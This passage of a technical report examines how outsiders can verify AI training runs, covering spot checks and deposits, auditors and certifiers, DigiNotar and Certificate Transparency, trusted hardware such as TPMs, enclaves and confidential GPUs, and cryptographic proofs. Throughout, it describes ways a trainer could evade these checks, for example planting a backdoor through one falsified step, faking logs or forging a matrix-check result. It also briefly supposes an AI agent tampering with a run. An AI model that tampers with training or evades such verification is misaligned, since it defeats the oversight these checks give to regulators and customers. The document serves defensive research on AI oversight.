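A verifier may be able to make cheating unprofitable without catching every cheat. Zhao and colleagues study a trainer who skips work to save money. Suppose a customer pays $2 million for a run that costs the trainer $1 million, divided into 1,000 equal stages, and the verifier replays 10 at random. An honest trainer earns $1 million. A trainer who skips 100 stages saves $100,000 but passes all 10 checks only about 35 percent of the time. Its expected payment is about $700,000 and its costs are $900,000,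 so it loses $200,000 on average. Skipping one stage is also unprofitable, because it saves $1,000 but carries a 1 percent risk of losing the $2 million payment, an expected loss of $20,000.

A few checks are enough here because a provider who skips more stages saves more but is also more likely to be caught. If the penalty is about as large as the payment, the number of checks need not grow with the length of the run. *SEDULity* (2025) gives a similar analysis for networks that pay people to train models. Repeat business strengthens the deterrent, since a provider who cheats on every job faces new checks each time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) likewise argues that the odds of being caught in a single round understate how well spot checks deter cheating.

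Under the rules of Su and colleagues, the trainer also puts down a deposit. Let p be the chance of catching the cheat, η the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest run, R the payment, L the penalty, S the saving from cheating, and V any other benefit to the trainer if the altered model is accepted. Honesty pays better when

(p − η)(R + L) > S + (1 − p)V.

In the fine-tuning example, the required deposit is about $2,436 if a committee checks 1 percent of the intervals, $493 at 5 percent and $256 at 10 percent. Each figure is close to the gain from cheating, about $24, divided by the share of intervals checked, plus the committee's fee.

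Deposits create a problem that Zhao and colleagues call the verifier's dilemma. If penalties keep every trainer honest, a paid verifier can approve every run without checking it, and then the penalties no longer deter anyone. To solve this, they have the trainer run a secret selection of stages, a fifth of them in their experiments, with one of two alternative random seeds. Either seed produces a valid model, and verifiers earn a reward for identifying which one the trainer used. A verifier who guesses is wrong half the time, and pays a penalty larger than the reward for each wrong answer.

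These schemes assume that everyone wants money. A trainer with another motive has a large V, which may not depend on how many steps it falsifies. Suppose a backdoor is worth $10 million to a foreign government and requires one false step, which the verifier has a 1 percent chance of finding. To deter cheating, the payment and penalty together would have to exceed $990 million even with no false rejections, and $1.98 billion at the 0.5 percent false rejection rate that Su and colleagues use. If the verifier checked only 459 of a million steps, its chance of finding the false step would be lower than the false rejection rate, and no deposit would be large enough.

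A deposit also has little direct effect on an employee or AI agent who tampers with a run, because the company pays the penalty, but it gives the company a reason to watch its own staff and systems. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer may have outside reasons to want an incorrect model. They suggest adding anomaly detection and limiting how much a few corrupted stages can change the model, but leave the details to future research.

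## People and institutions as certifiers

Spot checks need someone to carry them out and report the results honestly. Aguirre and Millet's proposal would accept "a trusted system or third party" for this job. Whether a person or institution deserves that trust depends on five conditions:

- Competence: the certifier can tell a false step from a harmless rounding difference, and has the staff and chips to look for one.
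- Access: the certifier can see the data, code, settings and checkpoints behind the steps it vouches for.
- Independence: the certifier gains nothing from a favourable result.
- Secrecy: the certifier does not leak what it sees.
- Liability: the certifier loses money, its licence or its reputation if it signs something false.

No party easily meets all five requirements. A trainer has the best access to its own run but is not independent, and giving an outsider more access increases how much they could leak.

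### What a trainer's signature covers

In the simplest arrangement, the trainer certifies its own work, and standards for this already exist. C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, maintains a standard for attaching signed records to photographs and videos. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the standard to models. A model's signed record contains a hash of the file, so a user can tell whether anyone has altered the model since the developer signed it. The record can also list "ingredients" with their own hashes, which for a fine-tuned model are the base model and the fine-tuning dataset.

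The guidance also suggests a separate record for each intermediate checkpoint, with the previous checkpoint and the training dataset as its ingredients. Even the small batches used in single steps can have records. A trainer who used all these options would produce something close to the training record described earlier, but the signature would show only that the trainer vouches for the list. C2PA gives no procedure for checking that training on the listed data turns one checkpoint into the next.

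SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, also describe components without proving how they were made. C2PA recommends signing SPDX files because version 2.3 files are unsigned, so an attacker who replaces a component can also replace its hash.

Some laws require documentation too. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on their training process and data, and to publish a summary of the training content. California's AB 2013, from the same year, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. Neither law, as adopted, requires evidence about individual training steps.

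### What an outside auditor must see

An auditor needs much more information to check such a declaration. In 2023, Choi and colleagues defined the "Proof-of-Training-Data" problem as how a trainer can convince a verifier that particular data produced a given set of weights. The trainer hands over a transcript with the ordered training data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. A valid protocol must accept an honest transcript with high probability, despite small hardware differences. It must also reject, with high probability, any transcript with false data that a cheating trainer could feasibly construct. The team has not proved mathematically that its own tests meet the second requirement.

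The auditor proceeds in four stages:

1. Check that the last checkpoint matches the finished model.
2. Hash the declared dataset to produce a random seed.
3. Check that this seed generates the recorded starting weights, and use it to work out the order of the data.
4. Run the memorisation test from the previous section, and replay any interval that looks suspicious.

The seed is there to prevent a kind of fraud that replay alone would miss. A trainer could declare harmless data and then search for a starting point from which those data lead to the finished model. In the simplest version, the "starting" weights are the finished weights and the run has no steps. A more elaborate version uses artificial examples designed to push the weights in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues block both by computing the seed as

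s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r),

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number the trainer chooses so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Changing one bit of one example changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of the data. A trainer who wants to design an example cannot know in advance what the weights will be when the example comes up.

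This works when the trainer has the data before it starts. If new data arrive during the run, the trainer can compute a new seed for each large batch of them.

The auditor also needs suitable chips, and for the largest models the trainer may own the only matching machines. An auditor who borrows them must make sure the trainer cannot interfere with the replay. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends secure test environments where the audited company cannot watch or influence the tests.

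### What the trainer risks

Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier is allowed to see the data, weights and code and will keep them secure. A company would have to trust the verifier a great deal, because the 810 gigabytes of weights in the Llama-sized example would fit on a portable drive, and whoever copied them would have the product. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

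Privacy law also limits who may see some datasets, and export controls can bar foreign nationals from some information. A company may worry that an auditor who works for several developers will carry ideas from one to another.

Other industries have ways to reduce these risks. Before a merger, companies often let a "clean team" examine confidential files in an isolated digital environment, and keep that team out of business decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as having auditors work on the company's premises, using monitored laptops, and splitting an audit so that no auditor sees everything. Auditors who leaked information would face contractual penalties and professional sanctions.

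The trainer can also show the auditor less. Choi and colleagues note that the trainer could disclose only hashes at first, then supply the full data and weights on a secure cluster during the check. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tested a system for mutually protected evaluations with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The test ran inside protected areas of NVIDIA chips, but only on small systems that were not in production. Such arrangements partly replace trust in the auditor with trust in the hardware.

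### Four levels of audit

How much an auditor can certify depends on how much it has seen. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this explicit. The levels apply to a company's safety and security practices as a whole, but each implies a different kind of evidence about training:

| Level | Typical length | Evidence about training | What the audit can miss | Rough cost |
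|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The company's statements about its training | Undisclosed runs and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training logs, parts of the data, records of chip use | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | The training data, and detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Collusion, compromised monitoring systems or tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
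| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all systems, signed hardware evidence, surprise inspections | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Certifying individual steps would need the kind of evidence that first appears at level 3. At level 1, auditors take the company's word for most things, and at level 2 they assume the company is not actively deceiving them and their samples are representative. The cost figures are loose estimates.

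Brundage and colleagues wrote that only level 1 was achievable in January 2026. They expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if companies and governments soon began investing heavily. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Under these recommendations, the auditors of the leading companies would still lack the evidence to certify training step by step.

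The proposal also warns against "portfolio blindness," in which an auditor examines a company's best-known model thoroughly but misses a riskier one that the company uses internally. Certifying every step of a single training run could lead to the same mistake.

### Who pays the auditor

In many industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to approve. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect of this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat and tested an alternative.

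Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported.

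The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

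Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 percent of audits, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Under the new rules, such false reports were 80 percent less common. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

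Better auditors do not explain the improvement, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once in the second year and reported more truthfully under the new ones. However, Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other sectors.

Some of the Gujarat audit design would suit the certification of training. The repeat visits took place a median of 10 days after the audits, by which time a plant's emissions could have changed, but a second checker of a deterministic training step could compare results exactly.

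The price of a certificate would also help show whether the auditor will do the checks properly. In the earlier example of a $1 million run with 1,000 equal stages, replaying 10 stages costs about $10,000 in computing alone. An auditor who charges $2,000 probably won't replay them.

But lazy auditors would be harder to catch in AI training than in Gujarat, where an invented reading usually differed from the second measurement. If a trainer is honest, an auditor can skip the replay and report that every step matched, and a second checker will agree. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical remedy from economics, which is to change something at random and see whether the auditor reports it. Zhao and colleagues proposed a way to do this for training, using a secret choice between two random seeds. For each replayed step, an overseer could also ask the auditor for a number that is computed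 partway through and does not appear in the trainer's record.

Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of eligible plants, but few companies train frontier models and few outsiders can check them. A developer would also have to give its data and weights to an auditor it did not choose, perhaps one that also works for a competitor. Central payment seems more practical. Brundage and colleagues in effect require it from level 3, where someone other than the audited company must pay. The Gujarat researchers raised the money for their study, so a permanent scheme would need another source, such as a fee on all large developers.

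Reforms that fundamentally change the incentives of third-party auditors are rare. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of none that had been enacted in any field. After accounting scandals, the United States created a body in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies, but the companies still choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

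### Committees and state inspectors

A regulator could require several auditors to agree before it accepts a certificate. If three auditors must all sign, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. But each additional auditor could also leak the trainer's secrets. If each has a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak rises from 5 percent with one auditor to about 14 percent with three. A single auditor could also block an honest trainer by refusing to sign, though requiring only two of the three signatures would prevent this.

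The calculation fails if the auditors share a weakness. Three firms that use the same replay software will all miss a fault in it, and if they depend on the same client, they may all want to please it. For level 4, Brundage and colleagues therefore specify several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies.

Unlike private auditors, a state inspectorate can demand access, arrive unannounced and punish a company that refuses. Brundage and colleagues think government involvement is probably necessary at level 4 for enforcement, legitimacy and access to secret information. But they don't want to rely on governments alone, because governments may lack the expertise and capacity to keep up with the industry.

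Gujarat's history supports that concern. The state's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to have failed. At the time of the study, the regulator oversaw about 20,000 plants and considered the private audits too inaccurate to use for enforcement, though it often punished violations when it had its own evidence. A certifier's findings therefore matter more if the body that can punish violations trusts them.

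States also have their own interests. A government that wants a hidden loyalty in a widely used model is a poor certifier of that model, even if its inspectors are competent. Choi and colleagues point out that countries may not trust each other's claims about military AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that inspection teams for agreements between rival states may need members from several countries.

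### A certifier under attack

An honest and independent certifier can still fail if someone breaks into its systems. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signs the digital certificates web browsers use to check that they have reached the real Google, for example, and not an impostor. Browsers around the world accepted DigiNotar's signature.

Fox-IT, the Dutch security firm that investigated the case, reconstructs the attack in its final report, *Black Tulip* (2012). An intruder entered the outer part of DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011, reached the section with the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the attack. But it had missed a certificate for Google's websites, which someone used in August to intercept the traffic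 of about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

Fox-IT could not determine the extent of the damage from DigiNotar's records. The intruder had taken over all eight certificate servers, which also held the logs. Some logs had been tampered with, so Fox-IT could not treat a clean log as evidence that nothing had happened. It identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), an interim report by the head of Fox-IT, notes that the false Google certificate did not appear in DigiNotar's records. Since nobody could list every false certificate, browser makers had to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether, which also disrupted many legitimate Dutch websites, and the company went bankrupt.

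DigiNotar had taken precautions that a certifier of AI training might also take. Its servers were in a highly secured room, and its signing keys were in a hardware module that staff activated with smartcards. But the servers were reachable over the company's internal network. While a key was active, the intruder could use a compromised server to make the module sign anything, without stealing the key. DigiNotar had almost no records of when staff had activated the keys.

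An independent auditor had also checked DigiNotar every year against a European standard, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. These audits did not prevent the failure, and investigators still found weak administrator passwords, no antivirus protection and insufficient logging.

A certifier of training runs should therefore keep its logs on systems that an intruder cannot alter from the signing machine. If the certifier does fail, a training certificate has an advantage over a web certificate, because another verifier can repeat the checks as long as the trainer has kept the record and enough checkpoints. A certificate that rests only on the failed certifier's word would be worthless.

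ENISA also criticises the design of the web's certificate system. Browsers accepted certificates from about 600 authorities, and any of them could vouch for any website, so an attacker needed to compromise only one. The same weakness would arise if regulators accepted a training certificate from any approved auditor, because a dishonest trainer could choose the most careless one.

### Public logs of certificates

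The DigiNotar attack helped motivate Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates authorities issue. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe how the logs use Merkle trees to prevent anyone from removing or changing old entries unnoticed. Suppose a log starts as the earlier toy tree, with four entries and the root 94, and adds a fifth entry with the hash 33. The new root is the remainder of 9433 after division by 97, which is 24. Anyone who saved the old root can ask for the hash 33, combine it with 94 and confirm that the result is 24. This shows that the first four entries are unchanged, without the person having to see them.

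Browsers enforce the system. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* normally requires a certificate to have signed receipts from two logs, or three if it is valid for more than 180 days, and at least two organisations must run those logs. According to DigiCert, a large certificate authority, Chrome gave authorities until 15 June 2026 to begin logging all their web certificates.

Several logs are required because a dishonest log operator could show different histories to different people. Laurie and colleagues therefore write that each log must itself count as a trusted third party. A trainer could similarly give a regulator one root for a training record and a customer another. Publishing each root in several independent logs would make this much harder.

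Logging a false certificate gives others a chance to notice it, but they may not, and logging does not stop anyone from using the certificate. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that the company Cloudflare uses for a public service. All twelve appeared in public logs. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says the company missed them until outsiders reported them in September 2025, although it runs such logs itself and sells monitoring to its customers. Its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it had too many certificates to review by hand. Fina said it had issued the twelve certificates for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

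False entries in a training log would be even harder to recognise. Cloudflare at least knew which certificates it had ordered, and an honest trainer could likewise notice if a compromised certifier vouched for a model in the trainer's name. But if the trainer cheats, everyone else sees only hashes, which don't reveal whether a step is false.

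## Trusted hardware as the certifier

Hardware attestation lets a verifier check a training run without repeating any of it, so the verifier doesn't need matching GPUs and the trainer can use ordinary programs whose rounding varies. A device in the trainer's machine signs a statement about which software the machine is running. If that software is the declared training program and nobody interferes with it, every step should be correct.

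The evidence concerns the program, not the arithmetic. If a faulty chip silently returns a wrong number, the attestation remains valid.

### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Its built-in firmware loads a small program called the bootloader, which loads the core of the operating system, the kernel. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and sends the hash to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) before handing over control. The TPM keeps these hashes in registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register but can only extend it:

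new value = H(old value, hash of the next component)

The toy hash from the Merkle tree example, with its remainders after division by 97, shows how this works. The register starts at 00.

| Component | Its hash | Calculation | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 17 | remainder of 0017 | 17 |
| Bootloader | 42 | remainder of 1742 | 93 |
| Kernel | 65 | remainder of 9365 | 53 |

Suppose an attacker installs an altered bootloader whose hash is 43. The register then goes from 17 to 94 and ends at 56 instead of 53. The altered bootloader can report a false hash for the kernel, but the firmware has already reported the bootloader's own hash. With a real hash function, the attacker has no practical way to return the register to the expected value.

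To collect the evidence, a verifier sends the machine a random number. The TPM signs this number and the register values with a secret key, producing a "quote". The random number shows that the quote is new, and the verifier compares the register values with those of approved software. No earlier code measures the first piece of firmware, so the verifier has to trust it.

Measured boot records which components start but doesn't block any of them. Secure boot, a separate feature, stops the machine if a component lacks an approved signature. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how signature checks keep unapproved software from loading, while attestation lets an outsider confirm what is running.

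### From dataset to certificate in AICert

AICert, the prototype behind the 2024 proposal, applies measured boot to fine-tuning. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes the process:

1. The developer supplies the inputs, including a configuration for Axolotl, a fine-tuning program.
2. AICert rents a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a cloud provider's server) and starts it from a standard system image. Registers 0 to 13 record the boot.
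3. AICert's server program hashes the certificate that identifies it to users into register 15.
4. It hashes the inputs into register 14.
5. It packs the inputs into a container, a self-contained software package, and runs Axolotl.
6. It hashes the outputs into register 8.
7. It requests a quote covering all the registers and returns this to the developer as an AI certificate.

A customer's software then checks that the quote comes from a genuine TPM and that the expected software was running. The customer compares the input and output hashes by hand.

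AICert binds a run's inputs to its outputs but does not certify each step. Millet writes in *AICert v1.0* that the tool records and certifies "each iteration of the model", but the documented process hashes the outputs only once, after Axolotl finishes. A customer has to infer that the steps in between were correct from the fact that the measured software ran them.

Aguirre and Millet listed further limits in 2024:

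- AICert works only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and only with data that are publicly available online.
- It covers fine-tuning, not training from scratch.
- No third party had audited it, and its robustness was untested.
- It does not detect poisoned models or datasets.

The prototype also relies on the cloud provider more than the proposal suggests. Aguirre and Millet describe the TPM as a chip on the server's motherboard, but AICert uses a virtual TPM, which is software that the cloud provider supplies, so Mithril Security lists the provider as a trusted party. Even a physical TPM does not protect a program's memory while the program runs, so someone who controls the host could change the weights during fine-tuning without changing any TPM register.

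### Protected processors and GOAT

A trusted execution environment isolates part of a computer's memory in hardware. The processor encrypts this memory and prevents other software, including the host's operating system, from reading or altering it. The environment can be an enclave, which protects a single program, or a confidential virtual machine, which protects an entire simulated computer with its own operating system.

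The processor also produces an attestation report. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the report contains a hash of the environment's initial code and settings, and the verifier's random number. The processor signs the report with a key that the manufacturer certifies as authentic.

GOAT, the 2020 system from Asvadishirehjini and colleagues, used an enclave as the protected processor. Training entirely inside the enclave would have been far too slow, so an untrusted GPU did the training and the enclave spot-checked its steps. The enclave also chose each batch and supplied the random numbers, which left a dishonest GPU operator fewer ways to influence the run.

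The enclave could check a step with less work than the GPU had spent on it. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. If the GPU claims that A × B = C, the enclave can pick a random vector r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. For example:

A = (1 2 / 3 4), B = (5 6 / 7 8), and the correct C = (19 22 / 43 50)

With r = (2, 3), B × r is (28, 38), and multiplying that by A gives (104, 236). The correct C × r is also (104, 236). If the GPU had reported 51 instead of 50, C × r would be (104, 239), and the enclave would reject it. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, computing the product the usual way takes a trillion multiplications, while this check takes about 300 million. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but floating-point arithmetic rounds its results.

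In practice, the gain was smaller because checking involves more than matrix products. The shortcut made checking about 2.2 times as fast for one family of image classifiers and 1.2 times for another. Combined with random checks, it made GOAT 2 to 20 times as fast as training entirely inside the enclave. If the enclave found no violation, it signed a message containing the hashes of the final weights and the dataset, the model's version number and the client's public key.

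GOAT did not require the verifier to trust the GPU or its maker, but it assumed that the client had supplied clean data.

### Confidential GPUs

Newer GPUs can join the protected environment. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture, according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. At start-up, the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Its driver, running inside a confidential virtual machine, then agrees on a secret session key with the GPU. The GPU next signs a report on its firmware and settings, and a verification service compares the report with approved values. Training can begin once this check succeeds.

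The GPU cannot normally read the virtual machine's protected memory, so the processor encrypts each batch of data and places it in ordinary shared memory. The GPU then copies and decrypts it. Each message carries a tag that exposes any alteration. Both sides also count the messages, so they can detect when an attacker records an old one and sends it again.

A confidential virtual machine can use up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data that travel between them, but the earlier Hopper GPUs do not. VentureBeat reports that a rack of NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips extends the protection to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A run on 16,384 GPUs, like Meta's largest Llama 3 run, would still need 228 such racks, or 2,048 virtual machines with eight GPUs each.

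Valid reports from 2,048 machines do not show that the machines worked on the same run or that no other machine took part. One remedy is to encrypt the traffic between machines with a key that each machine receives only after its report passes the check. The key would have to come from one of the attested machines, because a trainer who held it could admit any machine. The certificate would also need to cover every machine that replaces a failed one during the run.

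### A tool built for the opposite problem

Companies sell confidential computing mainly to customers who don't trust the owner of the machines. NVIDIA launched one such product, Confidential Bare Metal, on 21 October 2026. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), it lets developers of frontier models run sensitive work on other companies' dedicated servers. The product protects the developer's model and data from the server's owner.

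A verifier may instead distrust the developer, who chooses the software inside the protected environment. Isolation prevents the cloud provider's staff from editing the weights, but it does not stop the developer's own program from doing so. If that program lets the developer log in during the run, the developer can change the weights and still get a valid report. The verifier therefore has to know that the approved software does not allow such logins.

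### Binding the data and signing each step

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this newer hardware to certify training, fine-tuning and other operations. Its prototype combines an Intel confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For a training run, it hashes the dataset, settings, model design, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and finished weights. Intel's hardware then signs these hashes together with the GPU's report and its own measurement of the virtual machine.

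Large datasets do not fit in protected memory, so an attacker who controls the disk could show the program one dataset for hashing and another for training. PAL\*M prevents this by hashing each record when the training program reads it. Since programs usually read records in random order, it multiplies the hashes together and takes a remainder, which gives the same result in any order. For hashes of 17, 42 and 65 and a divisor of 97:

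17 × 42 × 65 = 46,410, with remainder 44

Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, so the attacker cannot answer a request for record 5 with record 9. An account of the training run must also include the order in which the program used the records. The combined hash does not show this order, so it has to follow from the measured code, the settings and the random seed.

PAL\*M added less than 11 percent to the time for common operations, compared with the same protected machine without it. Reading datasets from disk could add more. One statistical analysis of a collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332. The training experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, and the fine-tuning experiments used models with up to 8 billion.

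Like AICert, PAL\*M signs one statement for a whole operation. The same hardware could sign a record of individual steps if the training program added each step's hashes to a linked log. In the data-processing tests, producing the signed evidence from both chips took about one second. Pausing training for a signature after every step would therefore add about 11.6 days to a million-step run. Signing every 250 steps would add about 67 minutes, and the signatures would still cover every entry because the log is linked. These figures exclude the time to hash the weights.

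This approach also suits reinforcement learning. If the machines that generate and score the model's texts run attested software too, the log can show which program produced each text and score.

### The cost of confidential training

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared ordinary and confidential training on one machine with eight B200 GPUs:

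| Model | Ordinary | Confidential | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 1.13 |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 1.24 |
| About 43 billion weights, mixture-of-experts | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 1.11 |

Calculations inside each GPU were about as fast as before. The delay came from encrypting the data that GPUs exchange, and tuning the software did not eliminate it. The slowdown is smaller for text generation, where NVIDIA measured a throughput loss of 1.0 to 7.5 percent for a Qwen model, depending on the workload.

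The overhead could be much higher on a large cluster. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly through their network cards, but confidential mode blocks this on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested. The data must instead pass through the processors and the encrypted connection between processor and GPU, which carries about 10 gigabytes per second. Many AI clusters give each GPU a network connection about five times as fast. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across machines, so their 10 to 13 percent overhead for well-configured runs cannot be applied to a run on thousands of GPUs.

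A newer standard called TDISP would let GPUs and network cards access protected memory directly. The processor, GPU and network card would all have to support it, and Asad and Grunseid's system did not yet support it.

### Attacks after start-up

According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, but a training run lasts weeks. An attacker could exploit a flaw in the training software after the check and change the weights from inside the protected environment. A second attestation report might not reveal this, because it would repeat the start-up measurements.

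*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes EVOLVE, a system that monitors a program as it runs. EVOLVE modifies the program so that a small monitor checks both memory writes and jumps to addresses computed at run time. The monitor keeps a marker at 1 as long as only the requested operation changes the output, and sets it to 0 after a violation. The signed report includes this marker and the hashes of the input and output.

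EVOLVE has so far protected small models while they answer requests, not while they train. Its checks increased the time per request by a factor of 1.07 for a decision tree and 2.13 for a small neural network. The monitor cannot detect whether the approved operation is harmful.

### Refusing models without evidence

A certificate has an effect only if someone acts on it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every model, dataset or software package must pass before a company uses it. The gate checks signed claims about the data, code, settings, software versions and hardware behind a model, and confirms that the claims refer to the exact file being checked. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the file.

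In one example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run hidden code when someone opens it. The gate quarantines the model and asks for a safer format or better evidence of its origin. This check would help a company avoid careless mistakes. But Tan and colleagues use "attestation" for any signed claim, including one that a trainer signs without special hardware, and a gate that accepts such claims still has to trust the trainer. The gate could instead require a hardware quote for the training run.

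Tan and colleagues' paper is a proposal and reports no test results. They acknowledge that the gate cannot reliably detect subtle backdoors. A related standard, TRACE, uses hardware to sign records of what AI agents do (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*), but it does not cover how a model was trained.

### Whom the verifier still has to trust

Aguirre and Millet's fourth premise was that modern hardware can certify training without a trusted third party. In the systems described here, the verifier still depends on several:

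| Party | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Chip makers | Build working isolation, protect the signing keys and vouch only for genuine chips |
| Firmware authors | Write firmware that measures software correctly and has no exploitable flaws |
| Cloud provider or data-centre owner | Prevent physical tampering and, for AICert, run the virtual TPM honestly |
| Reviewers of the measured code | Find hidden functions and confirm that the approved hash belongs to the code they read |

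One company can fill several of these roles. NVIDIA makes the GPUs, signs their firmware, supplies the approved values and runs a service that checks reports against those values. A verifier can use another service but still needs NVIDIA's keys and approved values.

The code review can take more work than expected. A hash identifies a program but does not show what it does, so someone has to read the training code, the libraries it uses and the operating system around it, and then build the software to confirm that it has the approved hash. Mithril Security asks the community to look for backdoors in AICert, including its system image and the program that checks certificates. One review can serve many trainers if they run the same software, but each change to the measured code requires another review.

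Trusted hardware reduces what outsiders need to see. A chip maker can vouch for its chips without watching a training run, receiving the data and weights, or knowing which model it is helping to certify, so it poses less risk to a trainer's secrets than an auditor with full access. But a flaw in its chips or a stolen signing key could undermine many trainers' certificates at once. The fourth premise is therefore true only in the narrow sense that hardware can remove the need for an outsider to observe each run. It does not remove the need to trust outsiders.

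Researchers with physical access to machines have also defeated protections of this kind. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's design covers "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a device that reads data travelling between chips, but not "sophisticated physical attacks". PAL\*M and EVOLVE exclude all physical attacks from their scope.

Physical access matters most when the trainer owns the machines. A trainer who rents them from a cloud provider may never enter the building, and the verifier can rely on the provider to keep the trainer out. A company that trains in its own data centre controls the doors, the staff and the hardware, so a verifier who suspects the company would need both a valid signature from the machines and someone independent to guard or inspect them.

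## Cryptographic proof that a step was computed correctly

A company that controls its own data centre has another way to convince outsiders: it can prove mathematically that it computed each step correctly. The proof works whoever owns the machines, because nobody knows a practical way to make a valid proof of a false result. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, write that checking such a proof typically takes much less work than repeating the computation. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the private inputs, which in training are the weights and the data. (As Allen and colleagues note, people who work with cryptocurrencies often use "ZK" for any short proof, even one that hides nothing.)

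With a cryptographic proof, a verifier doesn't need matching GPUs, access to the trainer's secrets, or a signature from a chip maker. But the trainer has to do far more computing than the training itself requires.

### Checking a product without repeating it

The protected processor in GOAT already used the basic idea when it checked whether a GPU's result C equaled A × B by comparing A × (B × r) with C × r for a random vector r. This is called Freivalds' check, after the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds.

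A wrong product can pass if its errors happen to cancel. Take the same matrices as before:

A = (1 2 / 3 4), B = (5 6 / 7 8), and the correct C = (19 22 / 43 50)

Suppose the trainer knows in advance that the verifier will use r = (2, 3). It can then report the second row of C as (46, 48), adding 3 to one entry and subtracting 2 from the other. The errors cancel because 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 0. With another vector they do not:

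| r | A × (B × r) | False C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (104, 236) | (104, 236) | The verifier accepts |
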